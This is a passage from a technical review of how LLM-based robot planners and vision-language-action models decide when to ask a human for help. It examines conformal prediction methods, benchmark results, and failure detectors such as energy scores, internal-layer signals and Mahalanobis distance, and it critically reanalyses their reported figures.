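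The ambiguous tasks are of three types. In 42 percent of the pairs, the answer depends on the person's preference. For example, "Fill the food storage container with honey" is ambiguous when there is a glass container and a plastic one, and the robot should ask. Another 42.5 percent require common sense, such as knowing that two eggs for the blender probably means chicken eggs, not goose eggs. The remaining 15.5 percent require knowledge of kitchen safety. A good planner should resolve most tasks of the last two types without asking.

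Ivanova and colleagues compared three conformal methods on four language models, with a target of 80 percent. They used 100 examples for calibration, half of them clear and half ambiguous, and 800 for testing. KnowNo uses the model's confidence in each lettered option. LAP, from Mullen and Manocha's *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (2024), multiplies that confidence by a score for whether the action is feasible. LofreeCP samples many answers and measures how often they recur and how similar they are, so it doesn't need the model's internal probabilities.

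The table gives the share of tasks in which the planner asked for help and the coverage of the intended action. AmbiK measures coverage by counting how many of the keywords that identify the intended action appear in the prediction set.

| Method and model | Help, clear tasks | Help, preference tasks | Coverage, clear tasks | Coverage, preference tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 6% |
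| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% |
| LAP, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| LAP, Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 29% | 13% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 18% | 15% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 53% | 47% |
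| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% |

In every row, the help rate for preference tasks is nearly the same as for clear tasks, or lower. Help rates for the common-sense and safety tasks are also similar. A planner gains little from asking for help if it asks just as often when the task is clear.

According to Ivanova and colleagues, the planners rarely ask for help because the models, especially the GPT models, give the top option far more probability than the others, so the conformal set usually contains only that option. They connect this to earlier findings that training on human feedback makes language models overconfident. AmbiK's calibration and test tasks come from the same dataset, so the planners failed to ask even without a change of distribution.

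The coverage figures are harder to interpret. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 80 percent, random variation in the calibration sample moves coverage by about 4 percentage points, which cannot explain coverage of 9 percent. The theorem rules out such a result if the test cases resemble the calibration cases and both are judged by the same standard. The standards differ for preference tasks, where calibration accepts any object the person might mean, such as either container, but testing accepts only the one the person had in mind. That difference does not explain the low coverage on clear tasks, where both stages check for the same keywords.

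The way AmbiK counts requests for help may partly explain the zero help rates and low coverage. It counts a request only when the set has more than one option, so an empty set does not count as a request, whereas KnowNo's algorithm asks a person in that case. Empty sets would therefore produce both results. AmbiK lists a threshold of 1.00 for KnowNo with either GPT model, which fits this explanation only under one reading. If 1.00 is the lowest confidence an option may have, most sets would be empty. If it is the largest score an option may have, nearly every option should enter the set, unless the model gives all but its top option practically no probability.

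Other figures in AmbiK also conflict. Two simpler methods, Binary and No Help, use the same prompt to obtain a single action, which Binary then has the model label as certain or uncertain. Yet with GPT-4 on clear tasks, Binary's coverage is 69 percent and No Help's is zero. LAP's coverage with GPT-3.5 on clear tasks is 2 percent in the main results and 41 percent in a follow-up experiment.

The text and the tables give different figures for how often a set was larger for the ambiguous task than for its clear partner. According to the text, only LofreeCP reached even 10 percent. The table gives KnowNo 27 percent with GPT-3.5, 16 percent with GPT-4 and 40 percent with Llama-3-8B, and LAP up to 40 percent. The GPT figures are incompatible with the help rate, which is zero for both GPT models. The measure requires the clear task's set to contain at least one option, so a larger set for the ambiguous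 task would contain at least two and count as a request for help.

The 40 percent figure for Llama-3-8B, though possible, does not show that the planner recognized ambiguity, because the ambiguous task would have the larger set in many pairs even if set sizes varied at random. The figure would need to be compared with how often the clear task had the larger set. The planner asked for help at nearly the same rate on clear tasks (52 percent) and preference tasks (50 percent), which suggests that it did not distinguish between them.

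AmbiK is therefore better evidence about when these planners ask than about coverage. As a check, Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on the original kitchen scenarios. It succeeded in 79 percent of cases and asked for help in 85 percent, close to the original results. They suspect that KnowNo's earlier success owed much to simple and uniform tasks.

### Introspective planning and new scenes

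Liang and colleagues tried to make the planner's confidences more informative before applying the threshold. They built a knowledge base of 400 tasks. People marked the valid actions for each task, and the language model explained why those actions were valid. For a new instruction, the software finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new instruction in the same way before scoring the options.

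The tests also measured how often the robot was wrong when it acted without asking. At a target of 85 percent, KnowNo with GPT-4 asked for help in 72 percent of kitchen tasks. Of the actions it took without help, 37.5 percent were wrong, compared with 58.8 percent for KnowNo with GPT-3.5. The measure also includes overconfident choices, so it may count some lucky guesses about ambiguous instructions.

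A planner can make this many unaided mistakes and still meet its target. If it acts alone in 28 percent of cases and may fail in 15 percent, all the failures could fall among the unaided actions. The share of wrong unaided actions could then reach

0.15 / 0.28 ≈ 54 percent

The target limits mistakes across all cases, including those in which a person chose the action, so an unaided action is not necessarily 85 percent likely to be right.

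At the same target, introspective planning asked for help less often. It almost eliminated needless questions with GPT-4, which fell from 48 percent of clear instructions to 3 percent. Its unaided actions were also right more often, but there were more of them. Multiplying the share of unaided actions by the share of those that were wrong gives the frequency of silent mistakes among all cases:

| Test and model | KnowNo, help | KnowNo, silent mistakes | Introspective, help | Introspective, silent mistakes |
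|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% | 14.8% |
| Kitchen tasks, GPT-4 | 72.0% | 10.5% | 60.5% | 10.0% |
| Tasks with more safety cases, GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 1.6% | 71.5% | 7.5% |
| Tasks with more safety cases, GPT-4 | 77.5% | 7.9% | 63.0% | 8.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the frequency of silent mistakes hardly changed. In the fourth, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 had asked about almost everything, and asking fewer questions led to more silent mistakes, though none of the additional ones was unsafe. With GPT-4, the robot was set to carry out an unsafe action in 1 percent of cases under KnowNo and 1.5 percent under introspective planning, a difference of one case in 200.

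In a separate test, Liang and colleagues used 100 scenes with objects and instructions that the planner had not seen before. KnowNo ran with its conformal threshold. For introspective planning they tested only a version called direct prediction, in which the model names the acceptable actions itself and no threshold applies. The test therefore gives no coverage figure for introspective planning with conformal sets. Success here means that the set included the intended action:

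| Planner | Scenes | GPT-3.5, success | GPT-3.5, help | GPT-4, success | GPT-4, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, target 85% | Ordinary | 83.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| KnowNo, target 85% | New | 80.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 61.0% |
| Introspective, direct | Ordinary | 92.0% | 69.0% | 99.5% | 68.5% |
| Introspective, direct | New | 88.0% | 70.0% | 92.0% | 65.0% |

KnowNo's coverage held up fairly well. With 100 scenes, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so even the 80 percent for GPT-3.5 could differ from 85 percent by chance. The help rate rose with GPT-3.5 and fell with GPT-4. A different share of ambiguous instructions in the new scenes could also have changed these rates.

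Introspective planning with GPT-4 failed in 1 of 200 ordinary scenes and 8 of 100 new ones, yet it asked for help slightly less often in the new scenes. Confident misreadings would produce this pattern. The planner may still have asked for help in some of the eight failures, since a set can contain several options and omit the right one.

The scenes were new relative to the calibration set and the knowledge base. The objects may still have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so this is a milder test than the steel bowl disguised as ceramic. Liang and colleagues caution that their method cannot distinguish types of uncertainty, and that safety-critical systems using it might not be safe enough.

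### Feasibility scores

LAP tries to catch bad options with a second judgment. For each option y, the software multiplies the model's confidence by a feasibility score a(y):

p(y) = f(x)_y × a(y)

Mullen and Manocha tested several ways to obtain a(y). The simplest sets it to 1 if every object in the proposed action appears in the scene description and 0 otherwise, which removes actions with invented objects. In another, they give the language model the scene and the action, ask whether the action is "possible and safe", and use the probability of the answer "True". One example in the prompt is a metal bowl in a microwave, with the answer "False".

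If the scene description says "steel bowl", this second question could help. If the planner gives heating the bowl a confidence of 0.93 and the feasibility score is 0.05, the product is about 0.05, below the cut-off of 0.38 from the kitchen example. The products no longer have to sum to one, so they can all be low enough to leave the set empty. If the description says "ceramic bowl", the first score is 1 and the second is probably close to 1. If the second is 0.97, the product is 0.90, and heating the bowl stays in the set as the only option.

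In tests with GPT-4, LAP asked for help less often than KnowNo. At a success rate of 70 percent in the kitchen scenarios, LAP asked in 42 percent of cases and KnowNo in 63 percent. At a success rate of 60 percent in simulation, LAP asked in 8.9 percent of cases and KnowNo in 30.1 percent. Mullen and Manocha also observed better performance on scenarios with a safety component.

The researchers tried thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7 and plotted success against the amount of help for each, rather than calibrating a threshold, so these comparisons do not test coverage. The curves show how well the scores rank options across KnowNo's scenarios, but an engineer would still need to choose a threshold before knowing the right answers. A conformal threshold would give the usual marginal guarantee if the same feasibility score were used in both calibration and deployment.

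The scenarios also came from KnowNo, so the objects were mostly familiar. The closest test of novelty was an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on some kinds of ambiguity and withheld others for testing. When they fine-tuned all parts of the system for the simulated tasks, help rates rose by 14 percent on average, largely because of the withheld kinds. Unfamiliarity did lead to more questions here, but the unfamiliar element was a kind of vague wording, such as an unusual way to describe a position, not an object that resembles something else.

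A small additional experiment examined errors in the scene description. The vision-language model LLaVA listed the objects in 20 kitchen scenarios, and in four it included objects that were not there. A third version of the feasibility score helped to screen out these invented objects by using another vision model to check each object in a proposed action against the camera image. This check uses evidence that the planner does not have, but a vision model that also mistakes glazed steel for ceramic would confirm the error.

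### Fine-tuning for smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* trains the planner itself to produce smaller sets. The training minimizes the usual loss, which rewards confidence in the correct action, plus a penalty for unnecessary questions. If δ = 1 − q̂ is the lowest confidence at which an action enters the set, p_y the confidence in the correct action and p_max the confidence in its strongest rival, the penalty for one example is

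max(p_max − δ, 0) if p_y ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise

Training replaces the abrupt condition with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. The software recalculates δ at regular intervals because the confidences change as the model learns. With a cut-off of 0.38, a correct action at 0.48 and a rival at 0.44, the penalty is 0.06. If the correct action has a confidence of 0.03, there is no penalty, however confident the model is in the wrong one. Only the usual loss can then correct the mistake, and only if the mistake appears in the training data.

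The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-1B on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid of cells with keys, balls, boxes and doors. At a target coverage of 95 percent, the planner asked for help at 9.7 percent of steps, compared with 12.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Coverage was 98.7 percent with both methods. With an older loss function that penalizes large sets, including those without the correct action, the planner kept asking for help at every step. This happened because the model began so confident in wrong actions that small changes to its parameters barely affected the loss.

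They then tested the planner on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars in a smaller grid, without recalibrating the threshold:

| Fine-tuning | Coverage, familiar objects | Coverage, new objects | Help, familiar objects | Help, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 95.1% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| With the penalty | 98.7% | 98.1% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

Coverage stayed above the target for both planners, and neither asked for help more often. With the penalty, coverage changed little in the new setting. This is the most direct evidence among these planners that an old threshold can still work with new objects, but the change was easy to handle. The missions were the same four types as before, such as fetching one object and placing it next to another. The planner read a description of where everything was and chose among six moves, including turning left and going forward.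 A hydrant one step to the left calls for the same move as a box in that position. None of the 80 missions involved an object that looks familiar but requires a different action, such as a glazed steel bowl.

### Newer models and everyday use

Several of these results come from older models. AmbiK used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, and KnowNo's trials date from 2023. Current models are much more capable and would probably misread fewer household scenes, but they could be just as confident when they do. A lower error rate also lowers the calibrated threshold, which makes the sets smaller.

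Yuan and colleagues tested conformal help requests with a vision-language model in 2026. They try to correct its confidences before calibration by separating what the person wants from what the robot can achieve. The model first lists possible intentions θ with their probabilities, then scores the predicted outcomes y for each intention, and the software combines them:

P(y) = sum over θ of P(θ) × P(y | θ)

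Suppose a person asks the robot to insert a block into a hole, and is equally likely to mean the left hole or the right one. If the robot's predicted movements only reach the left hole, the outcome "left hole" has a probability of 0.5, and "none of the above" has the other 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.38, both enter the set and the robot asks for help. A single overall judgment might have put nearly all the probability on the left hole, because that was the only outcome the robot predicted.

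Yuan and colleagues report that this correction reduced overconfidence in situations the robot could not handle and kept coverage high with fewer requests for help. Such situations resemble novel inputs more than vague wording does. The correction still depends on the vision-language model detecting that an outcome does not match the intention. If the model misjudges what a predicted movement will do, both sets of probabilities can look reasonable and the conformal set can contain only the wrong outcome.

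Other research from 2026 examined whether language models ask questions on their own, without a conformal threshold. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) measured separately whether models recognize that a question is ambiguous and whether they ask about it, and found that they recognize ambiguity but rarely ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. It also describes a test in which software agents tended to invent missing details of a request instead of asking for them. In these studies the user has the missing information, so the results show that models ask too rarely, not that they fail to notice unfamiliar objects.

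None of these papers reports field data on conformal help requests, such as how often deployed agents asked for help, how often they acted alone and were wrong, or what was unfamiliar about those cases. The researchers arranged the settings for the physical trials and wrote or sampled the scenarios. In a home, mistakes an agent made without asking for help would also be harder to count than its requests, because someone would have to notice them.

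## Triggers that use something other than the model's stated confidence

A confident misreading may be detectable from signals other than the model's stated confidences, such as the size of the network's raw outputs or the distance between its internal features and those of the training data. An engineer can use such a signal to adjust the conformal score or threshold for each input, or as a separate alarm that makes the robot ask even when the prediction set is a singleton.

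### The level of the raw outputs

Adding 10 to all of a network's raw outputs leaves every softmax confidence unchanged. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* uses the information that softmax discards. It computes the Helmholtz free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

F(x) = −τ log Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

Here zₖ is the raw output for option k and τ is a temperature. The negative energy, −F(x), is high when at least one raw output is high. With τ = 1, the formula can be rearranged to

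zₖ = log f(x)ₖ − F(x)

so each raw output is the logarithm of that option's confidence plus the negative energy. Two scenes can therefore have the same five confidences and different energies.

The paper illustrates this with two photographs from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The classifier labeled one correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and the other incorrectly with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the correct class 27th. Their negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08, respectively.

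To use the difference, the method multiplies each option's adaptive score by a factor G(x) and recalibrates:

G(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(−βF(x)))

The constant β controls how sharply the curve bends near zero. G(x) nearly equals the negative energy for all but very low values. Multiplying the scores by G(x) is equivalent to giving each input its own threshold, q̂ / G(x), where q̂ is the recalibrated threshold. The marginal guarantee still holds because the program applies the same formula to calibration and new examples.

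Suppose ordinary kitchen scenes have a G of 12 and the recalibrated threshold is 10.56, so their adaptive threshold is 10.56/12 = 0.88, as before. If the glazed steel bowl has a G of 8, its threshold is 10.56/8 = 1.32. No sum of confidences can reach 1.32, so all five options enter the set and the robot asks. The single plastic bowl, with a G of 12, still has a set of one. A threshold that depends on energy can therefore separate these two scenes, which no single threshold could do.

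KnowNo uses the standard score instead, and the paper adapts its method to that score by dividing each confidence by G(x). If the usual cut-off of 0.38 applies at a G of 12, the steel bowl's second option, with a confidence of 0.03, enters the set only when G drops below about 0.95, so a drop to 8 would not change the set. The paper tests this version only on familiar kinds of images.

The main test of novelty for the adaptive scores ran a CIFAR-100 classifier, calibrated for 90 percent coverage, on scenes from Places365. The table shows average set sizes for three scores. The sorted and regularized versions both penalize low-ranked labels.

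| Score | Familiar images, ordinary | Familiar images, with energy | Unfamiliar images, ordinary | Unfamiliar images, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.17 | 3.16 | 6.18 | 86.76 |
| Regularized adaptive | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 5.53 |
| Sorted adaptive | 2.87 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 5.55 |

With the plain adaptive score, the sets averaged 86.76 of the 100 classes, so at most about 13 percent of them could have been singletons. A robot using this score would have asked a person about most of the unfamiliar scenes, although a list of 87 options would not help that person choose. The regularized score's ranking penalty keeps its sets short, and many of them could be singletons even with an average size of 5.5. At a 95 percent coverage target, energy raised the regularized score's average set size on unfamiliar images only from 8.95 to 9.05.

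Energy did less for errors on familiar classes. In the paper's ImageNet test with a 99 percent coverage target, coverage was 76 percent with or without energy for photographs whose correct class the model ranked between 11th and 100th. For the 66 photographs whose correct class ranked below 100th, coverage was zero either way, and energy enlarged the sets by about one option or less. Most of the change came from smaller sets for easy photographs.

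Unfamiliar inputs that produce large raw outputs are a more serious problem. The negative energy is at least as high as the largest raw output and exceeds it by at most τ log K for K options, or 1.6 with five options and τ = 1. A large output for any option therefore makes the input look familiar. The theorem about ReLU networks describes such inputs. In the bowl classifier that illustrated it, the negative energy rises from 2.0 at a scaling factor of 1 to 17.3 at a factor of 21. This makes the threshold about eight times tighter, so the energy term makes a singleton more likely as the network becomes far too confident.

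An experiment in the paper with two concentric groups of points shows the same tendency. Negative energy kept rising with distance from the boundary between the classes, but a point can be far from that boundary without being close to any training examples. Ordinary training does not make energy reflect closeness to training examples, because adding the same number to all of an input's raw outputs changes its energy but not the training loss. If the steel bowl's features match a ceramic bowl's, its raw outputs and energy match too.

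### Evidence from a language model's internal layers

A language model processes text through dozens of layers, and its stated confidence comes from the last one. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, built a conformal score from all of them. They apply the model's final output step to each layer's activations, which yields a next-token prediction for every layer. They then measure how much the question increases support for an answer y at layer ℓ:

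I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y without the question) − H_ℓ(y with the question)

H_ℓ is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. The method sums I_ℓ over the layers and rescales the totals within each question, so that the best-supported sampled response scores about 1 and the least-supported scores 0. An answer's final score is the average of this rescaled total and the share of samples that gave the answer. The usual conformal threshold then determines which answers enter the set.

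Suppose a planner answers the steel-bowl question 50 times, choosing heating 46 times and the counter twice. If the layers give the counter the most support and heating the least, the counter scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 and heating scores 0.46, so the right action ranks first. If the layers instead give heating the most support, heating scores 0.96 and ranks first, so the misreading is not corrected.

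Wang and colleagues tested the score on multiple-choice exam questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with SConU-Pro, which uses only the models' outputs, the score lowered the average share of sets without a correct answer from 14.4 to 11.9 percent and the average set size from 2.17 to 1.80 options. The improvement came from ranking the answers better, so a robot using this score would make fewer mistakes and ask for help less often. The exam subjects used for testing were absent from the calibration set but probably not new to the models. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the coverage guarantee holds under such a shift.

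Rescaling within each question discards information that might have revealed an unfamiliar input, because the best sampled response scores about 1 even when the layers support every response only weakly. An action that never appears among the samples also cannot enter the set. If the model chooses the counter 3 percent of the time, the counter is missing from all 50 samples in about 22 percent of cases.

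### Disagreement among models

An engineer can also train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The engineer can then average their confidences and build the prediction set as before. Suppose four of five planners each give 0.95 to heating the steel bowl and the fifth gives 0.95 to leaving it on the counter. The counter's average is only about 0.20, well below the cut-off of 0.38, so the robot heats the bowl. The average would reach 0.38 if two planners favored the counter. A separate alarm could respond when only one planner disagrees, but the robot would then ask more questions, because a single planner's odd mistake would also set off the alarm.

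Neither version helps if all five planners learned from the same training data to treat glaze as proof that an object is ceramic, because different starting points don't supply the example missing from that data.

Querying one model repeatedly takes less compute than training several networks, but the answers share that model's systematic errors, as KnowNo's repeated-prompt comparison showed. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a version of this on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and instructions directly to movements. They shifted each image slightly at random and measured how much the planned movements varied. In failed runs where part of the image was covered, this variation identified the steps just before failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49.6 percent. Separately trained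 networks might still do better.

### Distance from the training data

A feature-distance detector ignores the model's answer and measures how unusual the input's features are. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that vary by different amounts or tend to vary together:

d²(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Here φ(x) is the list of features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the rims of the training bowls average 5 millimeters with a standard deviation of 0.5, a steel bowl with a 3-millimeter rim is 4 standard deviations away, and d² is 16. The robot asks for help when d² exceeds a limit set using familiar scenes, even if its confidence that it should heat the bowl is 0.93.

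This distance keeps growing as an object moves away from all the training examples, unlike the trust score, which compares two distances. But if their features overlap, the steel bowl can still lie close to the center of the ceramic bowls in feature space and fail to trigger a question. A ceramic bowl with an unusual pattern might trigger an unnecessary one.

### Help triggers for vision-language-action models

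A vision-language-action model produces movements without choosing from a list, so it has no prediction set to measure. The robot instead asks for help when a failure score passes a threshold. Researchers usually define failure as not completing the instruction. A robot that places the steel bowl in the microwave as instructed has therefore succeeded, and a detector trained on outcomes labeled this way would learn to give the run a low failure score. This makes the detectors below better suited to detecting missed grasps and stalled movements than misunderstood objects.

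*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a small transformer to predict when a robot arm needs help. The arm's model, π₀-FAST, generates each movement as a sequence of tokens. For each token, the small transformer receives the entropy, the negative log probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty computed from the raw outputs. It therefore relies partly on the arm model's confidence, but it can learn patterns across a sequence that no single cut-off captures. The epistemic estimate falls as the largest raw outputs rise, so it shares a weakness with the energy score.

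The researchers recorded 160 runs on four tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in a sink, and an expert labeled every step at which the robot needed help. A further 469 runs covered the same tasks with objects moved, turned or replaced by unseen ones. They also tested the detector on 500 simulated runs with very different tasks and a separately fine-tuned robot model. Recall is the share of cases needing help that the detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right:

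| What the detector had to find | Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needing help | Familiar setups | 78% | 80% |
| Steps needing help | Changed setups | 43% | 73% |
| Failed runs | Familiar setups | 96% | 64% |
| Failed runs | Changed setups | 91% | 75% |
| Failed runs | Simulation, different tasks | 39% | 93% |

When the setups changed but the tasks stayed the same, the detector's recall for individual steps fell by almost half. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 27 percent of steps needed help in the familiar setups and 43 percent in the changed ones. The detector raised an alarm at roughly 27 percent of steps in the familiar setups and 25 percent in the changed ones, so the robot would have asked for help no more often despite needing it much more.

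Most failed runs in the changed setups still had at least one alarm. In the simulation, most had no alarm, although Karli and colleagues raised recall to 72 percent by also training on the changed setups. A detector trained on simulated runs reached 91 percent. More varied examples therefore helped considerably but did not close the gap.

Mahato and Ren's main detector is a linear probe that uses the activations of one OpenVLA layer to estimate whether failure is near. They ran 100 simulated episodes on five tasks under each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Among steps from failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 97.2 percent. When they shifted the camera image instead, without refitting the probe, its AUROC dropped to 68.9 percent.

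The 97.2 percent is weak evidence of how the probe would perform on new episodes, because fitting and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe also gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run on clean images. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 ordinary clean runs failed, but a person would have to respond several times in almost every run. Mahato and Ren tried color changes too, but these caused no failures and so could not test the probe.

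### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Recording failures is expensive and can damage equipment. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on successful demonstrations to learn what is familiar, and needs failures only for a final adjustment. The detector works like a counter. The software assigns each demonstration step a random list of plus and minus ones, then trains a small network to predict the list from the acting model's features, the robot's own position readings and the step number.

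The lists contain no pattern, so for a situation that appears n times the network can do no better than predict their average. As n grows, the pluses and minuses cancel out, and the average squared value of a prediction is

1 / n

The value is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so a high value suggests an unfamiliar situation. Huang and colleagues take the average or the highest of these values over the run so far. They then convert the result into a probability of success, using a two-parameter curve fitted to labeled successes and failures.

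On the standard simulated tasks, the estimate separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 87.6 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for a linear classifier trained directly on labeled successes and failures. In a test of 300 runs, the robot briefly handed control to an expert system when the estimate was low. Handoffs in 10 percent of runs raised success from 88.7 to 94.7 percent and cut failures from 34 to 16. Random handoffs in 9 percent of runs raised success to only 89.7 percent.

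More handoffs did not always raise the success rate, which was 92.0 percent with handoffs in 30 percent of runs. The researchers also chose which runs to hand off after seeing the scores for each complete run, which a working robot cannot do.

Huang and colleagues tested the estimates on benchmarks with altered objects, layouts, cameras and tasks. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). For the robot model π₀.₅, the score was 0.025 and 0.041 on the two altered benchmarks, compared with 0.067 on the original tasks. However, the researchers first refitted the two parameters with labeled runs from each benchmark, and a robot facing a new task would have no such labels. The error pattern also suggested that a few failures had received very high success estimates under some changes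 of lighting and meaning.

Results on a physical arm varied by task. For towel folding, which succeeded in 24 of 48 runs, the Brier score was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50 percent every time would have scored.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses no failure data and combines two signals: the Mahalanobis distance between the current features and those of the fine-tuning data, and the disagreement between the robot's successive plans. At each step the model plans a series of movements but executes only the first few, so its next plan overlaps with the rest of the old one. The detector divides the difference between the two plans by how far the robot is about to move. If the plans differ by 6 centimeters, this gives 2 for a delicate 3-centimeter movement and 0.2 for a 30-centimeter one. The detector raises an alarm when either the feature distance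 or the smoothed disagreement passes its threshold.

The researchers tested two robot models on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs each, and on a large set of altered simulated tasks. They measured detection performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection. The combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on the physical tasks. In simulation it averaged 0.94 for one model and 0.72 for the other. A random detector's score on this measure equals the share of runs that fail, so part of the difference between the two models may come from unequal failure rates.

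Plan disagreement worked well for detecting jerky movements, while feature distance was better when the robot repeated a failed action or fell back on a default one. Combining the two signals sometimes worked less well than using the better one alone. On a kitchen task with π₀.₅, disagreement alone scored 0.99 and the combination scored 0.74. The detector added only 1 to 2 percent to the time needed to plan a movement, whereas the competing methods drew 32 samples and were too slow for live use.

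A failure can also trigger neither signal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction. A robot could also carry the steel bowl to the microwave while its features remain familiar and its plan remains steady.

### Labeling the moment of failure

SAFE, an earlier detector, treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even the early steps, when the robot may still be acting correctly. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead use labels for individual steps. They first train a detector on rough labels computed from the size of the planned movements and the disagreement between successive plans. They then have people label only the runs about which this detector is most uncertain, and use those labels to refine it.

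The rough labels come from a weighted sum in which a higher total means more evidence of failure. Such a sum cannot count both unusually large and unusually small movements as evidence of failure, although a robot that moves wildly and one that freezes may both need help. The human labels have to correct this, but the entropy of the detector's own estimates determines which runs people label first. That entropy is 0.69 for a failure probability of 0.5 and 0.10 for a probability of 0.02. If the detector gives a failed run a very low failure probability throughout, that run goes to the bottom of the labeling list.

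Ma and colleagues tested the detector on ten long simulated tasks and three robot models, with 500 runs per model. The models succeeded in 81, 61 and 54 percent of runs. The detector located failures more accurately than existing methods, for both whole runs and individual steps. Its alarm threshold varies during a run and comes from conformal prediction on successful runs of tasks seen in training.

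### What calibration on successful runs guarantees

Calibrating a failure detector on successful runs limits false alarms among such runs, which is a different guarantee from KnowNo's. For example, with 19 successful runs and a tolerated error rate of 15 percent, the threshold is the 17th smallest of the runs' highest failure scores. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the 19, its highest score exceeds the threshold with probability 3/20, or 15 percent.

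The detector's guarantee places no limit on missed failures, because no failed runs were used to set the threshold. If a kind of failure produces the same scores as success, the detector catches 15 percent of those runs, the same as its false alarm rate. If that kind of failure looks smoother than an average success, the detector catches even fewer. KnowNo's guarantee can limit how often the correct action is missing from the prediction set, because its calibration data includes examples the model gets wrong.

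Even the limit on false alarms can fail on a new task. Successful runs may have higher scores because the surroundings are unfamiliar, and the robot would then ask for help repeatedly while doing well. Combining detectors weakens the limit further, because two alarms that each sound in 5 percent of successful runs can together sound in up to 10 percent.

Limiting missed failures requires calibration on examples of failure. Karli and colleagues tested such a method for comparison, with an entropy threshold set to miss at most 20 percent of the steps needing help. It caught 82 percent of these steps in familiar setups and 75 percent in changed ones, but only 32 and 45 percent of its alarms, respectively, were correct. It raised at least one alarm in every run. The guarantee also assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, but a new kind of mistake may not.

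The table compares the signals. Figures in different rows use different measures and tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Signal | Needs recorded failures? | Reads the acting model's own representation? | Performance on unfamiliar inputs or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | Yes | Average sets grew from 6.2 to 86.8 of 100 classes with one score, but only from 3.7 to 5.5 with another |
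| Internal layers | No | Yes | On new exam subjects, 11.9% of sets missed the answer, compared with 14.4% for an output-based method |
| Movement variation under image shifts (one model) | No | Yes, through its planned movements | No better than chance with part of the image covered |
| INSIGHT | Yes | Yes, through its output probabilities | Recall for steps fell from 78% to 43% in changed setups; recall for failed runs was 39% on different simulated tasks |
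| Linear probe on OpenVLA | Yes | Yes | AUROC fell from 97% to 69% with a different image disturbance |
| VLAConf | Only for the final adjustment | Yes, plus position readings | Brier scores of 0.025 and 0.041, after refitting on labeled runs from the new setting |
| VLA-FAIL | No | Yes, plus planned movements | Area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 and 0.72 on altered simulated tasks |
| FailureSpot | Yes | Yes | Threshold calibrated only on tasks seen in training, so its false-alarm limit does not carry over |

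## Does detecting novelty require the understanding it is meant to replace?

A planner heats the glazed steel bowl because the planner does not represent the difference between that bowl and a ceramic one. An engineer adds a novelty detector so that the robot will ask a person in such cases. But the detector must pick out the bowl as unusual, and it is not obvious how the detector could do this without the knowledge the planner lacked. The claim that it needs this knowledge has a one-line proof in its narrow form, which covers only help rules that depend solely on the model's output, but the broad form, which covers every detector, is only partly right.

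### Identical outputs

Let g be the help rule, which decides whether to act or ask, and let z(x) be everything it receives about an input x, such as the five confidences. If the steel bowl and a ceramic bowl produce the same z, then g returns the same decision for both. If g includes a random draw, it asks about both with the same probability. This holds for conformal sets, entropy limits and any other rule that receives only z.

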